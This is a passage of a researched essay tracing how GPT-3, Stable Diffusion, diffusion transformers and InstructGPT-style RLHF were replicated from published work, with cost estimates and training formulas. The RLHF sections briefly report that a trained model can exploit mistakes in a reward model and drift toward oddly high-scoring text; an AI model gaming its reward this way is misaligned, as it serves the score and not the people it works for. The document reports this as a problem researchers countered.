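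The new rule let a team copy GPT-3 with less compute, and Ben Cottier estimated a threefold saving. He put GPT-3's size and data into the formula, got a predicted loss of about 2.00, and looked for the model that would reach the same predicted loss with the least compute. That model had about 15 billion weights and 1.17 trillion training tokens, and needed 1.05 × 10²³ operations to train. His estimate depends on constants that later researchers questioned, but *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives a similar range, from 1.75-fold for models the size of GPT-2 to 4-fold for the largest. Amazon's AlexaTM, which had 20 billion weights and was trained on roughly as much text as Cottier's model, beat GPT-3 on some tests. Most developers of the first GPT-3 copies couldn't use the rule because they had finished training by the time DeepMind published it in March 2022.

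### The price of a training run

A reader of the GPT-3 paper could estimate the cost of rebuilding the model with a few lines of arithmetic. Training took about 3.15 × 10²³ operations. Nvidia's A100 chip, which came out in 2020, can do at most 312 trillion operations a second, but chips in a large cluster spend part of their time waiting for data from one another. If they reach 40% of that speed, each chip does about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ operations an hour, and the training run takes about 700,000 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $1.4 million. A cluster of 1,000 chips would finish in 29 days if nothing went wrong.

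OpenAI paid much more. It used an older chip, the V100, which can perform at most 125 trillion operations a second, and reportedly achieved about 21% of that. At that rate the run takes about 3.3 million chip-hours. Cottier compared OpenAI's costs with those of Meta, which trained a copy called OPT-175B two years later. His 90% confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Estimate | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
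|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including tests and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Meta's final training run cost about a seventh as much as GPT-3's, mainly because Meta had better chips. The simple calculation gives a figure close to the cost of Meta's final run, but it leaves out the related experiments, which made up most of the spending in both projects.

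Cottier also tried to work out how far money could replace skill. His model of the total compute bill amounts to

total = k × d × p / u.

Here p is the price of renting enough A100s for the final run if they always ran at peak speed, about $820,000 at Google's 2022 list price. The team achieves a fraction u of peak speed and pays a fraction d of the list price, and k is its total compute divided by the compute used in the final run. A leading laboratory that owns its chips might have d = 0.3, u = 0.5 and k = 2, for a total cost of about $1 million. A less experienced team that rents, with d = 0.63, u = 0.3 and k = 5, would pay about $8.6 million for the same model.

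From this he concluded that only the top three to seven laboratories could have rebuilt GPT-3 by May 2022 with $2 million of compute, but that four people with two years of combined experience could have done it with $10 million. He was 70% confident that this was roughly right. He admitted that the model is crude. For example, it leaves out how long the work takes, and a small group of hobbyists has no obvious way to get $10 million.

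### What Meta's logbook adds to the paper

Meta was the first organisation to set out to copy GPT-3 and report success. Susan Zhang and colleagues published OPT-175B in May 2022, with the same number of weights as GPT-3 and a similar design. Meta released its training code, gave the weights to researchers who applied for them, and published its engineers' daily log of the training run.

The GPT-3 paper gives the architecture, the main hyperparameters and a description of the data, but almost nothing about how the training run went. Meta's records show how much can go wrong even when the settings are known. Over about two months of training on 992 A100 chips, hardware faults forced its engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times, and they took more than 100 machines out of service. When the loss shot up instead of falling, they usually went back to an earlier saved copy of the weights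 and lowered the learning rate. They also put a tighter cap on the size of the updates, switched briefly to a simpler update rule that worked worse, and moved to a newer version of Nvidia's Megatron-LM code partway through.

Much of this is the sort of know-how that Collins's laser builders could get only from each other. Meta's engineers wrote a good deal of it down, including which warning signs came before a failure and which remedies didn't help. Readers can learn from the logbook that constant faults are normal and that a run in trouble can often be saved. But they still need engineers who can recognise a similar problem on different machines and fix it while expensive chips stand idle.

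Cottier counted 33 days of training in a 78-day project. On 992 chips, 33 days is about 790,000 chip-hours, fairly close to the 700,000 from the simple calculation.

Cottier judged that OPT-175B just met his definition of a replication, because it was about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 on average across the 14 tests that allowed a comparison. Readers of his study objected that people who used the model found it much worse than its scores implied. In January 2023 he added a note agreeing that both OPT-175B and BLOOM, another open model, were very likely significantly less capable than GPT-3. He said he probably would not have called OPT-175B a successful replication if he had started the project then. By that stricter standard, nobody had demonstrated a replication of GPT-3 in two years, even though several companies had built better models.

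### Who built comparable models, and who paid

Cottier's Rethink Priorities study covers nine models, including GPT-3. For each, he recorded the dates, compute, cost and team size, along with what the developers had published and why. He worked from papers and conversations with people in the field, and filled the gaps with estimates. He called a model "GPT-3-like" if it used all its weights for every token, learned by predicting the next token, and took at least 10²³ operations to train. Seven of the nine qualified. In a wider search up to September 2022, he found 13 such models. The table shows some of them, along with two that did not meet the definition.

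| Model | Developer | Weights | Training finished (estimate) | Main source of compute or funding | Cottier's comparison with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-alpha | Huawei, Peking University and others | 207 billion | October 2020 | Huawei and a state-backed laboratory | Worse |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | December 2020 | DeepMind | Better |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | June 2021 | Venture capital | Similar |
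| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | July 2021 | The two companies | Better |
| PaLM | Google | 540 billion | November 2021 | Google | Better |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | 20 billion | January 2022 | CoreWeave, a cloud company | Worse |
| OPT-175B | Meta | 175 billion | January 2022 | Meta | Similar, later revised to worse |
| BLOOM | BigScience, an open collaboration | 176 billion | July 2022 | French state agencies | Similar, later revised to worse |
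| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University | 130 billion | By August 2022 | Zhipu.AI, a start-up | Probably better |

Cottier was 90% confident that nobody surpassed GPT-3 before DeepMind did, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Meta announced its open copy 23 months after the paper, but had finished training it about four months earlier. The time from the paper to a trained open copy was therefore closer to 20 months, and much of it passed before Meta began the project.

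He was 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model was built by a company that did machine-learning research and had more than $10 million, either alone or with a university or government body. University groups, independent groups and very small companies had not built one on their own. Intelligence agencies might have built such models in secret, though he knew of no case.

Groups without that kind of money could take part only if someone else paid for the chips. EleutherAI began with free computing from a Google programme for researchers, but this was not enough for a model of GPT-3's size. CoreWeave then lent it chips without charging. In exchange, EleutherAI tested the hardware and found out what customers training large models would need, which CoreWeave lacked the staff to do. The company Hugging Face, BLOOM's main developer, organised hundreds of volunteers under the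 name BigScience, and two French research agencies gave them time worth about €3 million on a public supercomputer. In China, Zhipu.AI covered all the compute for the team at Tsinghua.

GLM-130B's developers reported that it beat GPT-3 by about one percentage point on MMLU, four on LAMBADA (a test of predicting the last word of a passage) and nine on a set of mixed tasks. Cottier suspected that they had chosen favourable tests, but thought the model was probably better overall. He did not think any freely downloadable model was yet uncontroversially better than GPT-3.

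### Did EleutherAI fail?

Cottier counts GPT-NeoX-20B as an unsuccessful replication because EleutherAI had formed to copy GPT-3 and produced a much smaller and weaker model. Its members said they could not get enough chips for a larger one, because CoreWeave had a limited budget and chips were scarce worldwide. Sid Black, who did the most work on the model, told Cottier that the group lacked computing more than talent and could probably have replicated GPT-3 if CoreWeave had offered more computing. After reading Cottier's doubts, Black put the chance at 40–50%. Cottier thought this was overconfident, since the group had never faced the problems of a full-size run, but he still put the chance above 20%.

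If Black is right, the project is weak evidence against the claim that an organisation with enough money can rebuild a system from its public description, because EleutherAI did not have the money. Scaling results published two months after the run ended also make the model's small size seem less of a problem. By Cottier's calculation, 15 billion weights would have been enough to match GPT-3's loss. EleutherAI's model had 20 billion, but its training used about 5 × 10²² operations, around half the number needed by that calculation, so it needed more training but not necessarily more weights.

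PanGu-alpha more clearly fell short of its aim. It had more weights than GPT-3 but trained on only about 40 billion tokens, or one for every five weights. The developers may have run out of time or money, or hit a technical problem they could not solve, but Cottier had no evidence showing which.

EleutherAI also relied on more than documents. Stella Biderman, another leading contributor, told Cottier that the team spent a lot of time talking to researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. It had already trained several models with 1 to 6 billion weights, and she thought it "probably got a bit lucky" on the big run.

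### Compute, expertise and conviction

According to Rethink Priorities, compute was the main obstacle. Cottier estimated that compute for a typical project of this kind cost 16 times as much as salaries (90% interval: 3 to 81 times). He put the cost of collecting GPT-3's raw text at about $660,000, roughly a thirtieth of the total compute bill. Once OpenAI had published its paper, developers didn't need a major new idea. Every team that succeeded had paid for or received about $1 million to $10 million worth of computing.

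He ranked expertise second among the obstacles. Salaries understate this one, because people who have trained a very large model before are hard to find. About 40% of the people on these teams worked on infrastructure, which means splitting a model across thousands of chips and keeping them busy. One researcher told him that universities struggle to hire such engineers and that the work doesn't fit the requirements of a doctorate. Only laboratories with teams of ten or more had succeeded, with the possible exception of BLOOM.

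DeepMind and Google had the means to overcome these obstacles, and Cottier thought they came after OpenAI only because they lacked conviction. Google took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told him that Google clearly had the resources to build such a model before OpenAI did, but she was unsure whether it would have been a priority. DeepMind was quicker because it was already paying attention to large language models. Geoffrey Irving, who had moved there from OpenAI in October 2019, said that his colleagues had begun building larger models soon after he arrived, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

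This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. It consists mostly of the timing of the models and remarks from a few people, who did not entirely agree. Turc thought GPT-3 was impressive as engineering but not surprising, which suggests that some people at Google already understood the case for scale. Conviction and resources can also be hard to separate inside a large company, where a team gets the chips only after convincing its managers.

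Knowledge passed between these laboratories through people as well as papers, as Irving's move shows. Similarly, Kaplan, Brown and several of their co-authors left OpenAI and helped to found Anthropic in 2021. Cottier's list contains no Anthropic model, so his study leaves out one of the most direct ways that knowledge of GPT-3 could have reached another company.

Cottier ranked publicity first among the things that sped up the copies, followed by donated computing and free software for training large models. OpenAI had tried to limit publicity by writing the GPT-3 paper in a way meant to avoid hype and publishing it without its usual blog post. For about seven weeks, few people searched for the model online. In mid-July 2020, people with access to the API began posting examples of GPT-3 writing working code, and interest rose sharply. Arrow had argued that any productive use of a discovery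 reveals some of it, and here the product probably drew more attention to the method than the paper did.

### How long OpenAI could have kept GPT-3 secret

Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, seven months before announcing it, and could have published the paper about four months earlier than it did. An OpenAI employee told the researcher Toby Shevlane that the company had held the paper back, partly out of concern about speeding up progress towards very capable AI. The employee described the wait as nerve-racking, because a rival might have published first. Cottier thinks this delay and DeepMind's longer one with Gopher both slowed the spread of such models significantly, but he did not estimate by how much.

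He also estimated that if OpenAI had published neither the scaling laws nor GPT-3, another group would have discovered the scaling laws or built an equally capable model within about six months (90% interval: 1 to 18 months). DeepMind was already moving in that direction, and the scaling laws paper, published in January 2020, left just enough time for a capable group to scale up from GPT-2 by May. However, GPT-3 arrived about 11 months earlier than trends in training compute and one researcher's opinion suggested (90% interval: 5 to 17 months). Nobody outside OpenAI announced a similar model until the South Korean company Naver did a year after the GPT-3 paper, which suggests that most of these projects began in response to it.

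Cottier's estimate of six months looks too short by his own figures. He also estimated that GPT-3's release sped up DeepMind and Google by six months. DeepMind finished Gopher seven months after the release, so if it would have taken six months longer without it, the first rival would have appeared about 13 months after May 2020, which is still within his interval. Public research and competition therefore probably limited how long OpenAI could have kept its methods secret to between several months and a year and a half, although this rests on one researcher's judgement of what would have happened without the release.

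Cottier expected companies to try harder to keep such secrets. In late 2022 he was 70% confident that the top three language-model developers would publish less on average in each following year, and 65% confident that Google would release fewer of its best models. He thought other groups would keep responding with open models for at least five years, as Meta, EleutherAI and BigScience had done. He also thought theft would become more tempting as models improved. He expected about 20 more organisations to build GPT-3-like models by August 2024. He would have predicted 100 based on falling costs alone, but he thought a shortage of skilled people would hold many back.

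All of these forecasts are based on a single family of models, and Cottier guessed that his probabilities would move by about 20 percentage points if GPT-3 proved a poor guide to other systems. One reader suggested that it might be, because smaller companies had matched OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 much faster. Cottier replied that Stable Diffusion, one of those rival image generators, cost much less to train because it needed only about a sixth of GPT-3's training compute and used newer chips.

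## 2015–2022: from university papers on image generation to Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion and its rival DALL-E 2 are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. To make a new picture, a program starts with pure noise and has the model clean it up in many small steps. University researchers worked out most of the method behind Stable Diffusion between 2015 and 2021 and published it with their code. Training a large model on billions of pictures cost more than most university groups could spend, and in 2022 a start-up paid for it.

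### Learning to remove noise

The idea came from physics, where diffusion spreads a drop of ink evenly through water. *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues, 2015) applied it to flexible models of images, whose probabilities normally can't be calculated because that would mean adding up a score for every possible image. The team, at Stanford and Berkeley, added noise to the training data a little at a time until only noise was left, and trained a network to undo each step. The steps have to be small because, when each one adds only a little Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, the step that undoes it is nearly Gaussian too, and the network has to estimate only a mean and a variance.

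Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, small photographs and pictures of bark and dead leaves, and released their code. Five years later, the next group in the chain knew of nobody who had shown that such models could produce high-quality pictures. Anyone could use the method during that time, but publication alone did not lead a company to build a good image generator with it.

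In *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* (2019), Song and Ermon of Stanford trained a network to estimate the score, the direction in which to change a picture's pixels to make it more like the training data. A network can learn this only near the examples it has seen, and a random starting picture is far from all of them. So Song and Ermon added noise of several strengths to the training pictures and trained one network to handle every strength. To make a picture, they followed the scores for the strongest noise first and then worked down to the weakest.

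A year later, a Berkeley team joined the two lines of work. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) kept the chain of small steps from 2015 but had the network predict the noise in a picture. They showed that this is closely related to estimating the score, because the predicted noise is the score multiplied by a negative factor. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, and lower is better. On a standard set of small photographs, the Berkeley model had an FID of 3.17, compared with 25.32 for Song and Ermon's model.

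Their noising formula is

xₜ = √ᾱₜ x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε.

x₀ is the original picture, with pixel values scaled between −1 and 1, and ε is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The step number t runs from 1 to 1,000. Each step has a noise setting βₜ, which rises steadily from 0.0001 to 0.02, and ᾱₜ is the product of (1 − β) over all steps up to t. The formula computes the noisy picture at any step directly from the original, so the training program does not have to add the noise step by step. With these settings, the picture fades as follows.

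| Step | Multiplier for the picture | Multiplier for the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 250 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 500 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 1.00 |

To train the network, the program picks a picture, a step and some noise at random, mixes them with the formula, and asks the network which noise it added. Writing ε̂ for the network's answer, the loss is the average of

‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t; θ)‖²,

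the squared error summed over all the pixels. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5, the noise for it is −0.4, and the step is 250. The network receives 0.72 × 0.5 + 0.69 × (−0.4), or about 0.08. If it guesses −0.3, that pixel adds 0.01 to the loss. Nobody could recover the noise from one pixel, but the network sees all the others and learns what pictures usually look like. The program then adjusts the weights in the same way as for a language model.

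The strict derivation gives each step a different weight in the loss. Ho and colleagues left those weights out, which makes the network concentrate on the noisier pictures, where the task is harder. This improved their FID from 13.51 to 3.17. A reader who knew the general idea but not this detail, which takes up one line of the paper, would have got much worse pictures.

To generate a picture, the program fills x₁₀₀₀ with random noise and applies this rule a thousand times:

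xₜ₋₁ = [xₜ − βₜ ε̂ / √(1 − ᾱₜ)] / √(1 − βₜ) + σₜz.

Each sampling step subtracts a small part of the predicted noise, rescales the result, and, except at the last step, adds a little fresh noise z of size σₜ. At step 500, it subtracts only about 1% of the predicted noise. Removing all the noise at once would produce a blur, because many different pictures could lie under the same noise and the network's best guess is roughly their average. With small steps, the image can gradually become one of those pictures.

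These formulas are short, but research papers on the subject often leave out the reasoning behind the design to save space. Turner, Diaconu and colleagues (2024) wrote a tutorial, *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models in Six Simple Steps*, to explain it. Anyone who only wanted to use the method could copy the Berkeley team's code.

### Compressing the picture first

In 2021 OpenAI's researchers showed that diffusion models could beat the best earlier kinds of image generator, but the models needed a lot of computation. Training one of their strongest models took the equivalent of 150 to 1,000 days on one V100 chip, and generating 50,000 test pictures took about five days on a newer A100. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues set out to reduce this computation so that more people could use the method. They worked at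 universities in Munich and Heidelberg, and they acknowledged support from the German Research Foundation and from the federal economics ministry, which funded them through a project on safe AI for self-driving cars.

The researchers who developed latent diffusion started from the fact that most of the data in a digital picture describes detail too fine for people to notice. A diffusion model that works on pixels has to process all of that data at every step. So they first trained an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder network that compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers and a decoder network that turns the grid back into a nearly identical picture. They then trained the diffusion model on these compressed pictures, called latents. When the diffusion model generates a picture, the decoder runs only once, at the end.

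The version in Stable Diffusion shrinks each side of the picture by a factor of 8 and stores four numbers at each position. A picture of 512 × 512 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, contains 786,432 numbers. Its latent contains 64 × 64 × 4, or 16,384 numbers, which is 48 times fewer.

The saving in training time was smaller. In a test on filling in missing parts of photographs, a compression factor of 4 cut one pass through the data from about 21 hours to about 7 and improved the results. Rombach and colleagues also compared compression levels on a single A100. Training was slow with little or no compression, and at a factor of 32 the autoencoder lost detail that the diffusion model could not restore. Factors from 4 to 16 worked well, and after two million steps the factor-8 model's FID was 38 points better than that of the model working on pixels.

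They borrowed from the transformer to make the model follow written prompts. Inside the diffusion network they added attention layers in which the queries come from the picture and the keys and values come from the prompt, so each part of the picture can draw on the words that matter to it. They also used guidance, a technique that Ho and a colleague had developed at Google. The network predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and the program exaggerates the difference:

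ε̂ = ε̂(no prompt) + s × [ε̂(prompt) − ε̂(no prompt)].

Guidance with s = 1.5 improved their text-to-image model's FID from 23.31 to 12.63. OpenAI's GLIDE, with about four times as many weights, scored 12.24. The German team released its code and trained models, so by the end of 2021 outsiders had the equations, a working program and a ready-to-use autoencoder.

### How the paper became a product

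Stability AI, a start-up led by Emad Mostaque, paid for a much larger version. The contributions came from several places.

| Contribution | Source |
|---|---|
| Lead developers | Robin Rombach of LMU Munich and Patrick Esser, a co-author of the 2021 paper who had joined the video software company Runway |
| Chips | Stability AI, using Amazon's cloud |
| Pictures and captions | LAION, a German non-profit that Stability AI helped to fund |
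| Network that reads the prompt | A version of CLIP whose weights OpenAI had published in January 2022 |

OpenAI had therefore supplied part of a model that competed with its own product. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* also credits ideas from DALL-E 2 and Google's Imagen, neither of which outsiders could download.

The developers saved compute by starting with small pictures. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* lists 237,000 training steps at 256 × 256 pixels, followed by 194,000 at 512 × 512 on a set of 170 million high-resolution pictures. Later versions continued from there, training on pictures that a program had selected as attractive based on ratings from early testers. In the last stages, the developers hid the caption 10% of the time so that the model also learned to predict noise without a prompt, which guidance requires.

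Rombach and Esser reported 150,000 hours of A100 time in the model card, about a fifth of the chip-hours in the simple estimate for rebuilding GPT-3. Mostaque put the market price at $600,000, or $4 per chip-hour. Stability AI said it had trained the model over a month on its cluster of 4,000 A100s, but 150,000 hours is about 5% of what such a cluster provides in a month, so most of the chips must have been idle or doing other work. The 150,000-hour figure leaves out the years of university research, and probably many of the experiments before the final training.

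Compression reduced the computation needed for each training step, but the developers trained Stable Diffusion on so much more data that it still used at least six times as many chip-hours as OpenAI's 2021 models, on faster chips. The resulting model could draw almost anything from a description, whereas OpenAI's 2021 models mostly drew objects from a fixed list of categories.

Stability AI gave the code to just over a thousand researchers in early August 2022. It released the weights to everyone on 22 August, eight months after the latent diffusion preprint and about four months after OpenAI announced DALL-E 2. The licence allowed commercial use but restricted some uses of the model. The model needed less than 10 gigabytes of memory on a consumer graphics card.

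Products followed almost at once, including Stability AI's own paid service, DreamStudio. Within about a week, according to the programmer Simon Willison, people could also use the model through the websites Replicate and Hugging Face, or through a free interface on their own computers. Investors put $101 million into Stability AI that August, valuing it at $1 billion, according to a co-founder's lawsuit quoted in Fortune (2023). Artists later sued Stability AI, DeviantArt and Midjourney, alleging that the companies' services used Stable Diffusion and that the model had been trained on the artists' work.

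Stable Diffusion is weak evidence that a company can turn a paper into a product with money alone, because two of the paper's authors led the training, using chips that Stability AI paid for. This resembles the case of the laboratories that built a working laser with help from someone who had already built one. Stable Diffusion does show that a group with a good method and little money can find a sponsor within months, and that a company can enter the field without first doing the research itself.

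### The dispute over credit and control

Stability AI's sponsorship did not give it control over the model. In October 2022, Runway put a newer version, v1.5, on Hugging Face. Stability AI asked the site to remove it, calling the release a leak of Stability AI's intellectual property. Hugging Face employee julien-c posted the request publicly under the title *Legal issue(s)* and invited both companies to respond.

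Runway's chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, replied that Esser and Rombach had developed Stable Diffusion and that Runway had breached nobody's rights. He thanked Stability AI for "the compute donation to retrain the original model". Stability AI then withdrew its request. Some users in the discussion argued that the request had never had any legal basis, because v1.5 was a further-trained version of models whose licence let anyone share modified copies. No court considered whether this argument held for a version that Stability AI had not yet chosen to release.

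The university group had a claim to credit too. Stability AI's launch announcement named Rombach and Esser as the project's leaders, but the public mostly associated the model with the company. On Wikipedia's *Talk:Stable Diffusion*, an editor objected to an article that listed Stability AI as the developer, since the method was essentially the Munich group's latent diffusion. Later accounts divide the credit differently. IEEE Spectrum, for example, says Runway created v1.5 with funding from Stability AI.

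The same IEEE Spectrum article says that v1.5 has been particularly implicated in producing child sexual abuse images. Runway eventually took down its page for the model, but someone else uploaded a copy. By then, neither the company that paid for training nor the one that released the weights could withdraw them.

Arrow's argument about information fits this case well. Stability AI paid for something that others could copy for almost nothing, and was left with its brand and services to sell. It also had little time to profit from any one version, since it released version 2.0 barely three months after the first.

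### The diffusion transformer and Sora

Most diffusion models up to 2022 used a U-Net, a network that shrinks a picture in stages and then enlarges it again. In *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, Peebles and Xie (2022) replaced the U-Net with a transformer. William Peebles was a Berkeley student on an internship at Meta, and Saining Xie was at New York University. They cut each latent into small squares and treated each square as a token. A 256 × 256 pixel picture becomes a 32 × 32 latent, which gives 256 tokens when cut into 2 × 2 squares. Halving the width of the squares quadruples the number of tokens and at least quadruples the computation.

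They trained twelve versions and found that those using more computation per picture made better pictures, whether the extra computation came from a larger network or from more tokens. Their best model reached an FID of 2.27 on ImageNet at 256 × 256, a record at the time. They also tried four ways of giving the network the noise level and the category to draw. After 400,000 training steps, the best had an FID nearly half that of the simplest.

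Peebles and Xie took much of the rest from other people's publications. They used Stable Diffusion's autoencoder unchanged, copied almost all their training settings from OpenAI's 2021 work, and did not tune the learning rate. At the speed they reported, 400,000 steps of their largest model took about 20 hours on a large group of Google's chips. They also published their code.

On 15 February 2024, fourteen months after that preprint, OpenAI announced Sora, which could generate a minute of video from a prompt. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) identifies Sora as a diffusion transformer and cites Peebles and Xie, Rombach and colleagues, Ho and colleagues, and Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues. OpenAI described compressing video in space and time, cutting the result into patches that each cover a small area over a short time, and training the model to recover clean patches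 from noisy ones. It also described training on videos in their original shapes and having another model write detailed captions for them. It left out the model's size, the amount of compute and the sources of the videos, and said it was withholding details of the model and its implementation.

Peebles had joined OpenAI by then and helped to lead the Sora project, so OpenAI had one of the method's inventors as well as his paper. Stable Diffusion 3, which Stability AI described a few weeks after Sora, also uses a diffusion transformer, and neither Peebles nor Xie worked on it. It is therefore better evidence that the paper was enough for an experienced team to use the method.

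Competitors soon released their own video models, even though OpenAI had withheld details about Sora. The Chinese company Kuaishou launched Kling, which it also described as a diffusion transformer, in June 2024, six months before OpenAI opened Sora to the public. In March 2025, HPC-AI Tech reported that it had trained a competitive video model, Open-Sora 2.0, for about $200,000, and it released the weights and code. The cost was low partly because the team started from the weights of a public image model, so it does not show what a rebuild from the papers alone would cost.

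### What developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Leading developers still name the general method but say much less about how they apply it. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, Peebles and two colleagues discuss why they use diffusion transformers and how tokens that span space and time help objects persist in a video. OpenAI's September 2025 safety document for Sora 2 lists only broad sources of training data, such as the public internet and partners. Google's short report on Veo 3, from the same year, explains that the model applies latent diffusion to sound and video together, but an outsider could not retrain the model from that description.

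Some Chinese companies disclosed much more. Alibaba published a long technical report on its video model Wan in 2025, along with code and the weights of a 14-billion-parameter diffusion transformer. OpenAI gave few details about the design of the image generator it added to ChatGPT in March 2025. It did say that the model was autoregressive, meaning that it builds a picture piece by piece from what it has already produced, as a language model builds text.

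Even so, most of the field still uses the published foundation. According to the survey *Generative Models* (2026), nearly all large modern image and video generators work on latents. Researchers also still publicly question parts of that foundation. *Scale as a Modality* (2026) presents diffusion transformers that work directly on pixels, without the compression that had made Stable Diffusion affordable.

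## 2017–2023: from papers on learning human preferences to ChatGPT

GPT-3 learned to continue text, not to do what a user asks. When OpenAI's researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it wrote three more story prompts. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), wrote the story. Researchers at two competing laboratories, OpenAI and DeepMind, had developed RLHF in a joint paper in 2017. Ten months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI explained how it had applied RLHF to GPT-3, so its competitors had time to act on the explanation.

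### From video clips to summaries

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to get more of it. This works well for games that keep score, but nobody can write a formula for a good backflip or a helpful answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) replaced the formula with a separate neural network, the reward model. Contractors watched pairs of one- or two-second clips of simulated robots or Atari games and chose the better clip. The reward model learned to predict their choices, and the program learned to earn a high predicted reward. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human judgements.

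Christiano and colleagues took much of this from earlier publications. Several groups had trained simpler programs on human rankings, and the formula linking rewards to choices dates from 1952. The 2017 team's contribution was to make the approach work with large neural networks. They also found that they had to keep collecting judgements as the program's behaviour changed, or the program could exploit mistakes in the reward model.

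OpenAI first tried the method on language models in 2019, but its contractors rewarded summaries that its researchers considered poor. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) dealt with this partly by giving contractors detailed instructions and regular feedback, and by answering their questions in a shared chat room. People preferred their 1.3-billion-weight model's summaries of Reddit posts to those written by the posters 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of the advantage came from writing longer summaries. OpenAI published the team's 64,832 comparisons, so outsiders could train reward models for this task without hiring anyone.

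### InstructGPT's three stages

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then applied the method to requests that customers typed into OpenAI's API. OpenAI released the paper on 27 January 2022, according to AIwire (2022), and posted it as a preprint in March. The researchers hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI.

The researchers first trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. This training used the same next-token loss as GPT-3's original training.

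Next the researchers built a reward model. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from the models, which gave between 6 and 36 pairs to learn from. Ranking answers is usually easier than writing them. The reward model reads a prompt x and an answer y and produces a single number, r(x, y). For a pair in which the contractor preferred answer y₊ to answer y₋, the loss is

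−log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The function σ turns the difference between the two rewards into a probability that a person would prefer y₊. Suppose the reward model gives the preferred answer 1.2 and the other 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model assigns the contractor's choice a probability of σ(0.8), or 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the rewards were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. The training program would then adjust the weights more strongly to raise the reward of the preferred answer and lower that of the other.

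In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes answers to about 31,000 prompts and the reward model scores them, so this stage needs no new human judgements. The program makes high-scoring answers more likely. It uses an algorithm called PPO, which OpenAI had published in 2017 and which limits how far each update can change the model. A model trained this way can still drift towards odd text that the reward model happens to score highly. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty and had the program maximise

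r(x, y) − β log[p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)].

Here p is the probability the current model gives to the answer, and p₀ is the probability it gave before reinforcement learning began. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02, so if training has made an answer 1,000 times more likely, the penalty is 0.02 × log 1,000, or about 0.14. They also mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text, because without it the model had become worse at several standard tests.

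For the largest model, the reinforcement learning run took about 1.6% of the compute used to train GPT-3. At the speed and price in the earlier estimate for rebuilding GPT-3, that is about 11,500 chip-hours, or $23,000. The real cost would be higher, because generating answers uses chips less efficiently and this figure leaves out the contractors and the experiments. Even so, an organisation that had already paid for a GPT-3-like model could easily afford the computing.

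### A small model that people preferred to GPT-3

The best-known result is that contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The researchers measured this by comparing each with a third model, a full-size GPT-3 that had only gone through the imitation stage. In a direct comparison of the full-size models, contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given a carefully chosen prompt with examples.

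These figures have limitations. The people judging the answers included the contractors who had produced the training data, and in most cases only one person judged each pair. The prompts came mainly from customers already using an early version of InstructGPT, so they probably suited it better than they suited GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues found that new contractors who had produced no training data had similar preferences, and that the result held for prompts customers had written for GPT-3. But the contractors were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons.

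On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, the small InstructGPT scored 55% without examples and GPT-3 scored 78%. So the result also doesn't mean that the small model was as capable as GPT-3. In its announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI described the training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had. For a competitor, this meant that the method would make a good language model much more useful but wouldn't make up for a bad one.

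### What OpenAI published and withheld

The paper is more detailed than the one on GPT-2, and readers could learn almost everything about the procedure from it.

| Part of the project | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Training procedure | Loss functions, learning rates, batch sizes, β and most other settings | Training code |
| Human data | Amounts, how OpenAI chose and instructed the contractors, and how often they agreed | The customers' prompts and the contractors' answers and rankings |
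| Models | Sizes, test results and sample answers | Weights |
| Commercial version | The fact that it used the same human data | Its exact training method |

The researchers also reported some of the problems they ran into. Reward models with 175 billion weights were unstable, so they used one with 6 billion. Training the reward model on the same comparisons more than once made it memorise them.

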